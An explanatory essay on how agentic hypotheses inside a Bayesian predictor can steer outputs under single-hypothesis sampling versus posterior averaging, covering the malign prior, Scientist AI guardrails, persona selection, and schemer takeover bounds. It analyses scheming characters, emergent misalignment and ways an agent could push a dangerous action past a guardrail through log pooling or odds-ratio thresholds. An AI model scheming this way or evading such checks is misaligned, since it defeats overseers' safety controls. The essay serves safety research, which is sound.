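# Sampling one hypothesis or averaging over many: how far each limits an agent inside a predictive model

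## What does it mean for a hypothesis to contain an agent?

A predictive model takes in data and returns probabilities for whatever the data leave open, such as whether it will rain on Thursday, which word comes next in a sentence, or whether a drug works. A Bayesian model assigns weights to many hypotheses about the process behind its data, with more weight on the ones that fit, and uses the weights to make predictions. A hypothesis here is a complete candidate explanation of the data, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to every question.

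AI safety researchers have noticed that a hypothesis might fit the data well and yet describe an agent (something that chooses actions to serve its goals) that controls what the hypothesis predicts next. People who acted on those predictions would be acting on the agent's choices. If the model samples one hypothesis and follows it, the agent may control everything the model outputs, whereas averaging over all the hypotheses limits the agent's influence on each answer in proportion to the weight of its hypothesis.

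### Weighing hypotheses

A town has one bridge inspector. The inspector approves a bridge, and it cracks within a year. The inspector then approves a second bridge. How likely is the second bridge to stay sound for a year?

Perhaps the inspector is honest and competent, and one in ten approved bridges cracks through bad luck. Perhaps the inspector takes bribes, and six in ten crack. Or perhaps the inspector is honest but uses a faulty gauge, and four in ten crack.

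Each hypothesis starts with a prior, the weight it holds before the data come in. A common rule gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Each hypothesis is written as a string of bits in some fixed language, and each extra bit halves its prior. Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a prior of this form, proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the hypothesis in bits. If the honest inspector takes 20 bits to describe, the bribed one 21 and the faulty gauge 22, their priors are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

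The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the observed data, here the crack. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives its posterior mass, which is the probability of that hypothesis after the data are taken into account.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | Likelihood of the crack | Posterior mass | Chance that the second bridge stays sound |
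|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inspector | 20 bits | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Bribed inspector | 21 bits | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Faulty gauge | 22 bits | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

To calculate the posterior average, also called the posterior predictive, we multiply each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior probability and add the results: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.54. Before the crack, the same sum with the priors as weights came to 0.71. One of the three may be the true hypothesis, the one that matches the process generating the data, but we can calculate the average without knowing which one it is or deciding whether the inspector takes bribes.

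The prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of length, so a hypothesis 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and one 30 bits longer starts with about a billionth. Data can undo this, since a hypothesis 10 bits longer catches up if it makes the observations about a thousand times more probable than its rival does. But if two hypotheses have given the same probabilities to everything observed so far, the ratio between their weights is still the one set by the prior.

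Description length depends on the language, and nobody has found a principled way to choose one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites theorems showing that switching from one universal programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a constant. But even a constant of ten bits can change a hypothesis's prior weight by a factor of about a thousand.

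### Agents in the world and agents behind the predictions

All three hypotheses about the bridge contain an agent, the inspector, who is dishonest in the bribery hypothesis. That hypothesis gives a high probability that the inspector will write "sound" about the next bridge, but a probability of only 0.4 that the bridge is sound. Both predictions are truthful, even though the inspector is a liar. A hypothesis contains an agent, then, if it describes agents in the world, who may cheat and scheme, and its predictions follow from what those agents and everything else in the world are like.

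A fourth hypothesis makes the same claims as the bribery hypothesis about the inspector, the money and the crack. It adds that the whole record comes from a simulation, and that the simulation's operator wants a certain convoy to drive over the second bridge. So far the operator has let events run exactly as they would in a town with a bribed inspector. For the question about the second bridge, the operator picks 0.99.

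This fourth hypothesis is agentic, meaning that an agent inside it chooses its predictions to bring something about. It and the bribery hypothesis both gave the crack a likelihood of 0.6, so only its length counts against it. If the simulator and the convoy add ten bits to its length, its mass is 1/1,024 of the bribery hypothesis's, or about 0.0006. That ratio stays the same as long as the two hypotheses make the same predictions about what people observe.

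A good way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the prediction depends on what its reader will do with it. The bribery hypothesis gives 0.4 because of steel and money, and it would give the same number to a reader who was going to ignore it. The simulator gives 0.99 because somebody will read it and send a convoy, and it would have no reason to give that number to a reader who had no convoy to send.

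A truthful forecast can also depend on who hears it, because the forecast may change the event. A published prediction of a bank run, for example, can start one. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero (a research organisation with Bengio as its scientific director), gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants above all to forecast the result correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Predicting well includes taking account of a forecast's effects, but choosing the forecast, or the result, for the sake of an outcome is steering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole design on the difference between honestly predicting what agents do and being an agent that makes predictions to influence what happens.

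The idea behind the simulator and its convoy has a serious literature, which developed around the Solomonoff prior. This is the most general length-based prior, and its hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Some short programs compute entire universes, and life may evolve in some of those universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many programs will therefore contain agents with preferences, and that these agents would have a reason to alter their simulations to change the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.

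*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a later forum post on researcher Paul Christiano's version of the argument, names the two universes involved. In Predictoria, somebody predicts with the Solomonoff prior. Adversaria has simple laws, and a civilisation has evolved there that cares about influencing other universes. The civilisation runs many exact simulations of what Predictoria's important decision-makers observe, then tampers with them just after an important decision. A decision-maker who gives weight to the hypothesis "my observations come from Adversaria" must, to that extent, expect to see whatever the civilisation chooses to show next, which can change the decision.

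The post describes an earlier doubt that this was an attack at all. If the simulation hypothesis deserves its weight, a good reasoner should give it that weight, and nobody has tricked anyone. The objection has some force, because an agentic hypothesis is a claim about where the data come from and could in principle be true. The post now rejects the objection because of a flaw in the prior. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts, so it may take Adversaria more seriously than a person with ordinary background knowledge would. Even so, the post's guess is that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The distinction between the two kinds does not depend on how much mass agentic hypotheses hold, which is disputed.

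### Why human data settle half the question

Any model that learns from human writing will give nearly all of its posterior mass to hypotheses that contain agents. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out that people write for purposes such as persuading, entertaining and coordinating. A hypothesis with no people in it would have to record every advertisement and every alibi as a separate brute fact. It would be very long and would still predict new examples badly. A hypothesis that includes people with motives can explain the same text much more briefly.

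A model of the world *should* contain agents. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes a model whose data include many people saying that the Earth is flat. A poor model concludes that the Earth is flat. A better model explains these statements as coming from a group of agents who hold false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons. That explanation also fits everything else known about the planet, so the model gets the Earth's shape right.

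Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that a posterior that models a malicious agent will also give a high probability to the harm that agent does. A system that withholds risky answers would then withhold more of them. This seems right for an agent in the world that the hypothesis describes, such as the inspector, but it does not apply to the simulator. In that case, the agent also chooses the estimate of harm, and an agent that wants the convoy to cross will choose a low one.

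Finding that a model contains agents, even malicious ones, is no cause for alarm. A bound on an agent's influence depends only on the posterior mass of agentic hypotheses.

### The Scientist AI

That bound matters most for the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this design as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves in pursuit of goals. A Scientist AI would have no goals and would only explain the world and answer questions about it.

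It has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, each an account of causes and effects that might explain the data, and weighs them by prior and likelihood as in the bridge example. The inference machine, called the Predictor in the 2026 paper, then takes a question and outputs a probability averaged over the theories. In LawZero's example, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Since nobody can list all theories, a neural network has to approximate the average. A helper called the Explainer proposes unobserved facts that may bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each of these facts is and can average over several sets of them.

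Two measures are meant to keep goals out, and the first is to label the text before training. A language model that learns from raw text estimates how likely a person is to write certain words, and people write plenty that is false or self-serving. The developers of the Scientist AI would therefore label direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim is false. Whether a claim is correct becomes an unobserved variable, and the model must give it a probability. In the bridge town, "the inspector wrote that the bridge is sound" and "the bridge is sound" would be two separate statements.

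As the other measure, Bengio and colleagues require that training depend only on a fixed dataset and the prior. Developers may not use what happens after people use the Predictor's answers to reward it or to choose between versions of it. The Predictor may still forecast consequences when asked, but it is never rewarded or selected for bringing them about, which is why Bengio and colleagues call it "disinterested".

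Careful labelling changes what the hypotheses have to explain, and the rule about rewards keeps the training process from producing an agent of its own, but neither removes an agentic hypothesis from the posterior. The Predictor is trained to match the posterior average, so if agentic hypotheses hold some of the mass, a perfectly trained Predictor reproduces their contribution. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may include theories with hidden goals. They expect such theories to lose weight, both because hidden goals take extra bits to describe (ten bits divide the prior probability by 1,024, and elaborate schemes would need many more) and because they tend to worsen the fit to real data. They also say that the threat needs more research. The 2026 paper shows that a Predictor is safe in the limit of unlimited computing power, but only on the assumption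 that the posterior itself, behind a filter for harmful answers, is safe enough.

That assumption matters because one intended use of the system is as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action does harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. A single estimate that is wrongly low could allow a disaster.

### One hypothesis or the average

A system with weighted hypotheses can answer by sampling one hypothesis or by averaging over all of them. In single-hypothesis sampling, it draws a hypothesis at random, with probability set by posterior mass, and gives that hypothesis's answer. In the bridge town, it would return 0.4 on about three draws in five, and 0.9 or 0.6 on nearly all the others. About once in 1,700 draws, it would select the simulator's hypothesis and return 0.99. The agent would then control that answer and every later one for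 as long as the system kept the same draw, roughly as if a language model had settled into a character. A variant that always uses the most probable hypothesis, known as the MAP, would return 0.4 every time. In posterior averaging, the simulator's 0.99 is multiplied by its weight of 0.0006 before being added to the sum, and the answer is still 0.54 to two decimal places.

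## What happens when a system commits to one sampled hypothesis?

A language model that continues the bribed bridge inspector's report will probably print "sound", and people may take that word as advice about the bridge. The model's answer is the text it predicts, so an agent that a hypothesis merely describes can end up choosing the words people act on, just by being the character whose words the model is producing.

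The model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop is called self-conditioning because the model's own sampled output becomes evidence for its next prediction.

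### Many characters at once

In 2022 the writer known as janus argued that language models work as simulators. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work* describes the model as simulating a weighted mixture of the processes that could have written the text so far, because the text rarely settles which one did. This mixture produces a distribution over next tokens. In Bayesian terms, each process is a hypothesis, such as a physicist writing or a novelist inventing a physicist, and the distribution is the posterior average.

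Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising performer and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot that agrees to do the same hasn't picked an object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. When the questioner gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits everything it has said. If the questioner regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had fixed on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work the same way, with many in play at any moment and each new line ruling some out.

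Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A scripted player guessed letters for a few turns while the model hosted the game. They then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch the player asked for the secret word, and in each of the others the player asked whether the secret was a particular word that also fit the letters so far. A host with a real secret would confirm one word and deny the rest. Standard chat models failed whatever their size, and so did models with a searchable memory of the conversation.

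Baldelli and colleagues also prove that such a host cannot succeed. When two possible secret words both fit the conversation, there is some guess whose correct reply depends on which word is the secret. A model that sees only the conversation has the same reply probabilities whichever word it is, so it cannot always reply correctly.

The failure persists in recent products. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice (*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, 2026). In this game, the host picks a five-digit number and scores guesses at it. ChatGPT claimed each time to have chosen a number, but it contradicted its own scores in all five games. Kocakir and Ugurdag attribute this to the model having no record of a number it never wrote as a token. The hardware stores intermediate results as the model runs, but they depend only on the tokens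 and the network's fixed weights.

A model can commit early if it has somewhere private to write. Shanahan and colleagues mention a hidden monologue that records the object, and some newer systems keep the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. If the model writes "the object is a walrus" there at the start, it has actually sampled one hypothesis at that point.

### How training shifts the weights

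According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text. Developers such as Anthropic then select and refine one of these characters by training the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and characters who would have given the Assistant's reply gain weight in the mixture.

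This would explain an odd result called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to slip security holes into ordinary coding work also expressed a wish to harm people. Somebody who sabotages a client's code is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so the training would have given malicious characters more weight in general. The broad change disappeared when researchers kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, since supplying bad code on request is little evidence of a person's character.

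*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to character traits form early in the first phase of training, and that artificially adding them still steers the finished assistant. We would expect this if later training mostly selects among characters the model can already produce.

But a finished assistant is more than a reweighted mixture of characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to request a harmless task if a coin lands heads and help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The model had to continue the *user's* text and report the flip. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, the same model before its assistant training typically put both outcomes near 50%. A good predictor has no reason to expect a coin to land on the side that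 leads to the harmless task, so something in the assistant training had changed the model's predictions about the rest of the world.

Marks and colleagues also describe how something outside every character could control a model's answers. If developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice, who is well informed, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The deception would come entirely from the switching, since neither character lies.

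Others doubt that selection will remain an accurate description. A reply to the forum copy of *The persona selection model* cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which heavy training on long tasks gradually distorts the Assistant's character until it is unrecognisable. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. These objections concern the theory as an account of training. Within one conversation, the network's weights are fixed, and a mixture of characters is still a useful first approximation.

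### Averaging at every step still commits

*R²A* (2026) gives a formula for persona selection. The probability of a whole conversation is the sum, over all characters, of the probability that the model selects the character times the probability that the character produces that conversation. The formula describes a single selection that holds for the entire text. This appears to conflict with the twenty-questions example, which seems to show that a model selects nothing at the start and instead averages over the possibilities again at every token.

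The answer is the chain rule of probability. Let w(h) be the starting weight of hypothesis h, and let P(text | h) be the probability that h gives to a stretch of text. The mixture as a whole gives that text the probability

M(text) = the sum, over all h, of w(h) × P(text | h).

Suppose the system has already produced some text. By Bayes' rule, the weight of h is now w(h) × P(text so far | h) / M(text so far). To get the posterior average for the next token, we multiply each of these weights by the probability that h gives to the token, and add up. The result is

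M(text so far + token) / M(text so far).

The probability of a three-token text is the product of three such fractions. M of the empty text is 1, so the product is M(1 token)/1 × M(2 tokens)/M(1 token) × M(3 tokens)/M(2 tokens). Everything cancels except M(3 tokens). At any length, the product similarly reduces to M(whole text), which is the sum of w(h) × P(whole text | h) over all hypotheses h. This is exactly the probability of the text under single-hypothesis sampling.

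A system that averages over all its hypotheses at every token, samples from that average, and treats each sampled token as evidence can produce the same texts, with the same frequencies, as a system that picks one hypothesis at the outset and uses only that one. Averaging in this way therefore does not prevent the system from committing to one hypothesis.

Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated two kinds of host for Bulls and Cows. One drew a secret number before the first guess. The other had no secret, and scored each guess as if the secret were a random number from those still consistent with its earlier scores. Guessers averaged 5.92 guesses against either host, over 300 games with each, and no test on the finished games can distinguish the hosts.

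The regenerate button can undo a commitment to one sampled hypothesis, because it rewinds the text to a point where several hypotheses were still possible. This matters to someone studying the model, but much less to someone who has already acted on what it wrote. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about role play. Once a chatbot's words affect the world through its users or through email, the distinction between acting for itself and playing a character who does so starts to seem unimportant.

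### A schemer with one per cent

Suppose a model gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that an honest character is speaking and 0.01 to the hypothesis that a schemer is. On each turn the model answers a question like "should I go ahead?" The schemer says yes with probability 0.9 and the honest character with probability 0.1, so each yes multiplies the schemer's odds by nine.

| Answers so far | Chance of this run | Schemer's weight | Chance that the next answer is yes |
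|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| One yes | 0.108 | 8% | 17% |
| Two yeses | 0.018 | 45% | 46% |
| Three yeses | 0.008 | 88% | 80% |

At the first question, the schemer barely affects the average. The honest character alone would answer yes 10% of the time, and the mixture answers yes 10.8% of the time. After three unlucky samples, the schemer has most of the weight, and the model has updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

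A reader of the table may conclude that takeover is only a matter of time, since the model keeps producing text and any run of yeses is enough. *The Waluigi Effect mega post*, a much-discussed forum essay, argued along these lines. It calls the character that developers want a "luigi" and its rebellious opposite a "waluigi". A waluigi can behave well for a while, the argument goes, but a luigi never behaves badly. One bad line therefore proves that the character is a waluigi, while no amount of good behaviour rules that out, so a long enough conversation must end with the waluigi.

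Commenters found a mistake in the essay's original argument, which its author conceded was "sloppy". Suppose the luigi always prints A, the waluigi prints A or B with equal probability, and each starts with weight one half. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, which makes a B on the next turn less likely. However long the conversation runs, the total chance of seeing a B never exceeds one half, the waluigi's starting weight.

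In general, a hypothesis's weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. In the schemer's case, the first answer is yes with probability 0.108, which raises the weight to 8.3%, and no with probability 0.892, which lowers it to 0.11%. The expected weight is 0.108 × 8.3% + 0.892 × 0.11%, or 1% again. The model's own sampling can raise or lower the weight on any given turn, but it doesn't change the weight on average.

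This limits how often a takeover can happen. If we stop each conversation when the schemer's weight first reaches one half, and let the others run on, the expected weight is still 0.01. If a fraction p of conversations stop, they contribute at least p × ½ to that expectation, and the others can't contribute a negative amount. So p × ½ is at most 0.01, and p is at most 2%. In general, the chance that a hypothesis ever reaches a weight of c is at most its starting weight divided by c.

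In the example, the chance that the schemer's weight ever passes one half is about 1.1%, which is below this limit. The weight passes one half when the yeses first outnumber the noes by three, and it is always 88% at that moment, so the chance of getting there is 0.01/0.88. As the conversation goes on, the weight approaches 1 in 1% of cases and 0 in the other 99%.

Sampling therefore gives the schemer a one per cent chance of controlling a whole conversation, instead of a one per cent share of the influence on every answer. Its average influence is the same either way. But if a million people each start a fresh conversation with this model, about 10,000 of them will be talking to the schemer throughout, and it can follow a consistent plan in advising them. When harm takes several coordinated steps, that is much worse than a one per cent tilt in everybody's answers.

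### Where real models break the assumptions

The chain-rule identity and the bound on takeover hold if the system samples from the average and updates by Bayes' rule. Real language models meet these conditions only approximately.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the updating directly. They showed models 50 outcomes of a biased coin, let each model continue the sequence, and checked whether its predictions stayed the same on average, as a martingale's must. Over 25 further flips most models passed. Over 100 flips they failed more often, and with data from a normal distribution nearly all of them failed even on shorter runs. The models were of the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exact results are dated, but the explanation Falck and colleagues give for the pattern still applies. If a model has a 1% chance of departing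 from Bayes' rule at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, so a takeover bound that holds for a short answer may fail over a long one.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that models reasoning step by step tended to move further towards the side they already favoured. The models reasoned about forecasts, moral disputes and paper reviews, and a separate model scored how strongly each step favoured a conclusion. A Bayesian reasoner's present belief should not predict the direction of its next change, but the models' beliefs did so in 51 of 54 set-ups. On moral and political disputes, a model at 0.8 moved about 0.06 further upwards per step than a model at 0.2. The study measured opinions, and whether the finding carries over to characters is a guess. If it does, entrenchment would push the probability of a schemer down if it starts at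 1% and up if it has already reached 60%.

Conversations between copies of one model look like a clearer case of drift. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics and found that each model's debates ended in a style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. They also recount Anthropic's finding that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to near-wordless "spiritual bliss". A perfect Bayesian sampler could do this only if it had assigned such an ending a probability of about 90% from the beginning. That is possible, since a hypothesis may describe characters who change. But it seems more likely that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's mood and the bias compounded, an explanation Ko and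 Geiping also mention. The martingale bound does not cover a bias that grows every turn.

The bound also weakens when earlier text drops out of the model's limited context window. Commenters on the Waluigi essay noted that this partly rescues its argument. If the model in their example can use only the last ten letters, the waluigi's weight can never fall below about one in a thousand, so a B remains possible on every turn and must eventually appear. With a window of a thousand letters, the wait would be longer than any conversation. A model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

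Developers often adjust the sampling program with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. At a temperature of 2, the program takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the schemer example, this raises the chance of a yes on the first turn from 11% to 26%, and the schemer's expected weight after that turn from 1% to 2.2%.

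Always taking the most probable token is safer in that example, because the model then says no every time and the schemer's weight shrinks. But suppose the honest character says yes 60% of the time and the schemer still says it 90% of the time. Now the most probable answer is always yes. The model updates on each yes as if it had been sampled, even though it was guaranteed, so each one multiplies the schemer's odds by 1.5. After twelve turns the schemer's weight is certain to have passed one half, whereas sampling from the model's own probabilities would have kept the chance of that to 2%.

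The bound covers only text that the model samples, but other people write much of what a model reads. A user who types three yeses into the model's side of the conversation raises the probability of the schemer to 88% without the model having to sample anything unlikely. Milder shifts happen without anyone intending them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations and found that it stayed close to the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing help but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that models' stated beliefs and behavior shifted both after deliberate persuasion and after plain reading or research.

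### Could a system ignore its own words?

All of this depends on the system treating its own output as evidence about who is speaking. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this as a delusion, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for information about its task. It proposes treating each output as an intervention, something the system did rather than observed, so that the system learns only from how the world responds.

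The remedy works very well against the schemer. If a model ignores its own answers and gets no outside evidence about who is speaking, the schemer's weight stays at 1%, and each answer is yes with probability 0.108 regardless of earlier answers. Suppose a dangerous plan needs ten yeses in a row. This model produces them in about two of every ten billion conversations. A self-conditioning model produces them in about one of every 290, nearly always because the schemer has come to dominate its predictions.

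A mixture of hypotheses can produce long, coherent text only if the text commits to something. Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a Bulls and Cows host that ignored its earlier scores when scoring each guess. It had contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth turn, and in all of them by the seventh. Even a host that took its earlier scores into account on 19 turns out of 20 contradicted itself in 12% of games. Essays and computer programs need the same consistency, because the second half has to follow from the first.

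A system that answers separate questions with probabilities can avoid this trade-off. When asked about the second bridge, it reports 0.54 without drawing "sound" or "cracked" at random, and it doesn't need to treat that 0.54 as evidence when it answers the next question.

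## How far can a minority hypothesis move an average?

Let e be the combined posterior mass of all agentic hypotheses. Every other hypothesis counts as honest here, and together these hold the remaining 1 − e. For any possible answer to a question, let h be the average probability that the honest hypotheses give it, and let a be the average probability that the agentic ones give it. The posterior average is then

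(1 − e) × h + e × a.

Without the agentic hypotheses, the system would report h. Its actual report differs from h by e × (a − h). Since a and h are probabilities, a − h lies between −1 and 1, so the agentic hypotheses cannot move the probability of any answer by more than e. In the bridge town, the simulator raised the reported chance that the second bridge stays sound by 0.0006 × (0.99 − 0.54), which is less than 0.0003.

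This formula doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, so a brilliant simulator with a weight of 1% can move an answer no further than a stupid one with the same weight. A thousand simulators can't exceed the limit by coordinating, since e already includes all their weight. But the formula only measures the distance from h, which can itself be wrong. If the honest hypotheses all overlook a crack in the bridge, the average will overlook it too.

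The bound also holds only if the system averages probabilities, and many systems combine predictions differently. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare the weighted average, which they call linear pooling, with logarithmic pooling. A logarithmic pool raises each predicted probability to the power of its member's weight, multiplies the results together and rescales them to add up to 1. One factor close to zero can make the whole product small, so any member can nearly rule out an outcome by giving it a low enough probability.

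Suppose the honest hypotheses put the chance of some harm at 5%, and an agent with 1% of the weight wants a lower figure. It can lower the average no further than 4.95%. In a logarithmic pool, it can get the figure below 2% by claiming that the chance of harm is 10⁻⁴³. This matters in practice because a neural network uses a logarithmic pool when it adds up the raw scores of several parts before converting the total into probabilities. Designers also have a good reason to choose logarithmic pooling, since *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that it typically forecasts better than averaging on real data, perhaps because experts who give an outcome a low probability have more influence on the result. That extra influence improves forecasts only if the experts are honest.

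### Denying a harm and inventing one

An agent that wants to hide a harm does best by giving it a probability of 0. If the agent's hypothesis has weight e and the honest estimate is h, the average is then (1 − e) × h. With e = 0.01, the agent can lower the honest estimate by at most 1%, whatever its size. An agent that wants to invent a harm gives it a probability of 1, and the average becomes (1 − e) × h + e.

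| Honest estimate of the harm | After denial | After invention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00000099 | 0.010001 |
| 0.02 | 0.0198 | 0.0298 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.99901 |

In the first row, denying harm hardly changes an estimated risk of one in a million, while inventing harm makes it ten thousand times larger. This helps a guardrail, because an agent that wants a dangerous action to go ahead has to deny the harm. Inventing harms can make the system refuse safe actions, which is inconvenient and sometimes worse, but it can't get a dangerous action approved.

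The last row shows where the advantage ends. Suppose an emergency system closes a bridge only when the average probability of a collapse is at least 99%. The honest hypotheses put the probability at 99.9%, but the agent denies that the bridge will collapse. The average drops to 98.9%, and the bridge stays open. A small minority can always prevent near-certainty, so a safety system should not require near-certainty before it acts.

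Guardrails that compare two risks are also more exposed. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail estimates how much an answer would raise the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. (The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.) Suppose that, without the agent, the estimated probability of harm is 5% if the system answers and one in a million if it doesn't. Answering then multiplies the odds of harm by about 53,000. An agent with 1% of the weight can predict no harm if the system answers and certain harm if it doesn't, which changes the estimates to 4.95% and just over 1%. The odds ratio falls to about five, so a guardrail with a limit of ten would let the answer through. Subtracting one probability from the other avoids this problem, because the difference only falls from about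 5 percentage points to just under 4.

Expected values need a separate limit. Suppose an agent claims that sending the convoy will save ten million lives, and the honest hypotheses predict it will save nobody. If the agent's hypothesis has a weight of 1%, it adds 100,000 lives to the expected benefit, which would outweigh almost any ordinary drawback. The agent can move an expected value by up to e times the range of outcomes it can claim, so a system that adds up benefits needs to cap those benefits as well as keep e small.

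### Thresholds and margins

Suppose a guardrail has a threshold of 0.02 for the probability of harm, and let e be 0.01. An agent that denies the harm lowers the average to 0.99 × h, where h is the honest estimate. This is below 0.02 only if h is below 0.02 / 0.99, or about 0.0202, so denial changes the decision only when h is between 0.02 and 0.0202. An action with an honest estimate of 0.03 fails the test whatever the agent claims. Developers can close the gap by lowering the threshold to 0.0198.

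If the agent invents a harm, the average rises to 0.99 × h + 0.01, where h is the honest estimate. The average reaches the 0.02 threshold when h is about 0.0101, so the agent can block any action with an honest estimate between 0.0101 and 0.02. This range is about fifty times as wide as the range in which denying a harm changes the decision. If the threshold were below 0.01, the agent could block every action, however safe.

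A trained system only approximates the posterior average, and Bengio and colleagues recommend adding a margin for the approximation error. If that error can be as large as 0.005, the guardrail has to block everything above 0.0148 to be sure of catching every action with an honest estimate above 0.02. Of this total margin of 0.0052, the agent accounts for 0.0002 and approximation error for 0.005, which is 25 times as much.

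### Plans that need several wrong answers

The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues concerns harms that require many coordinated wrong safety judgements, or very large errors. Suppose a plan has three steps and the guardrail must approve each one. Every honest hypothesis gives each step a 5% chance of harm, the agent gives each step zero, and the threshold is still 2%.

If the system draws one hypothesis and uses it for the whole run, it draws the agent's with probability 0.01, and the plan succeeds. If it draws independently for each question, it must draw the agent's hypothesis three times in a row, which has probability 0.01³, or one in a million. This assumes the system ignores its own earlier answers, since self-conditioning would make the draws dependent. If the system averages, it reports 4.95% at every step and blocks all three. With averaging, as long as e stays the same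 from question to question, the plan can never succeed when the honest estimates are above the threshold by more than e.

Fresh draws look good here only because the plan needs three wrong answers. If it needs just one and the agent has 100 attempts to get it, fresh draws have a 63% chance of producing at least one. With a single draw for the whole run, the chance is still 1%.

Using only the most probable hypothesis would also stop the plan, if that hypothesis is honest. A small e does not guarantee that it is. Suppose 200 honest hypotheses that differ only in unimportant details share 99% of the mass equally, so each has just under 0.5%. A single agentic hypothesis with the remaining 1% is then the most probable, and the agent controls every answer.

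Using only the most probable hypothesis can also make learning far slower than averaging does. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* compares limits on each method's total squared error over an endless series of predictions. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the limit is about ln(1/w) for the posterior average and about 1/w for the most probable hypothesis. For a true hypothesis 20 bits long, with weight 2⁻²⁰, the limits are about 14 and about a million, and in some cases the second method's error is that large. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* notes that both methods eventually converge.

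A system that finds only a nearly optimal hypothesis may not converge. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) proves that if a predictor is allowed to choose a description slightly longer than the best one, it can keep choosing hypotheses that have memorised the past data. Its expected squared error then stays at a quarter or more, as if it were always certain that a fair coin would land heads.

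In a weighted majority vote, each hypothesis votes to approve or block, with weight proportional to its posterior mass. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) says that people rarely use random draws directly in practice and can combine the voters this way instead. An agent with 1% of the vote can change the result only if the honest hypotheses are almost evenly split.

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, explain why the vote is wrong at most twice as often as a fresh random draw. The vote is wrong only when hypotheses holding at least half the weight are wrong, and a random draw is then wrong at least half the time. The vote can also do much better than a random draw. If hypotheses holding 49% of the weight are wrong on every question, a random draw is wrong 49% of the time and the vote is never wrong.

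But a vote ignores how much danger the losing hypotheses predict. If hypotheses with 49% of the weight predict disaster with certainty and the rest give it no chance, the vote approves the action, even though the average probability of disaster is 49%.

The table below assumes that e is 0.01 and that all the honest hypotheses oppose the agent.

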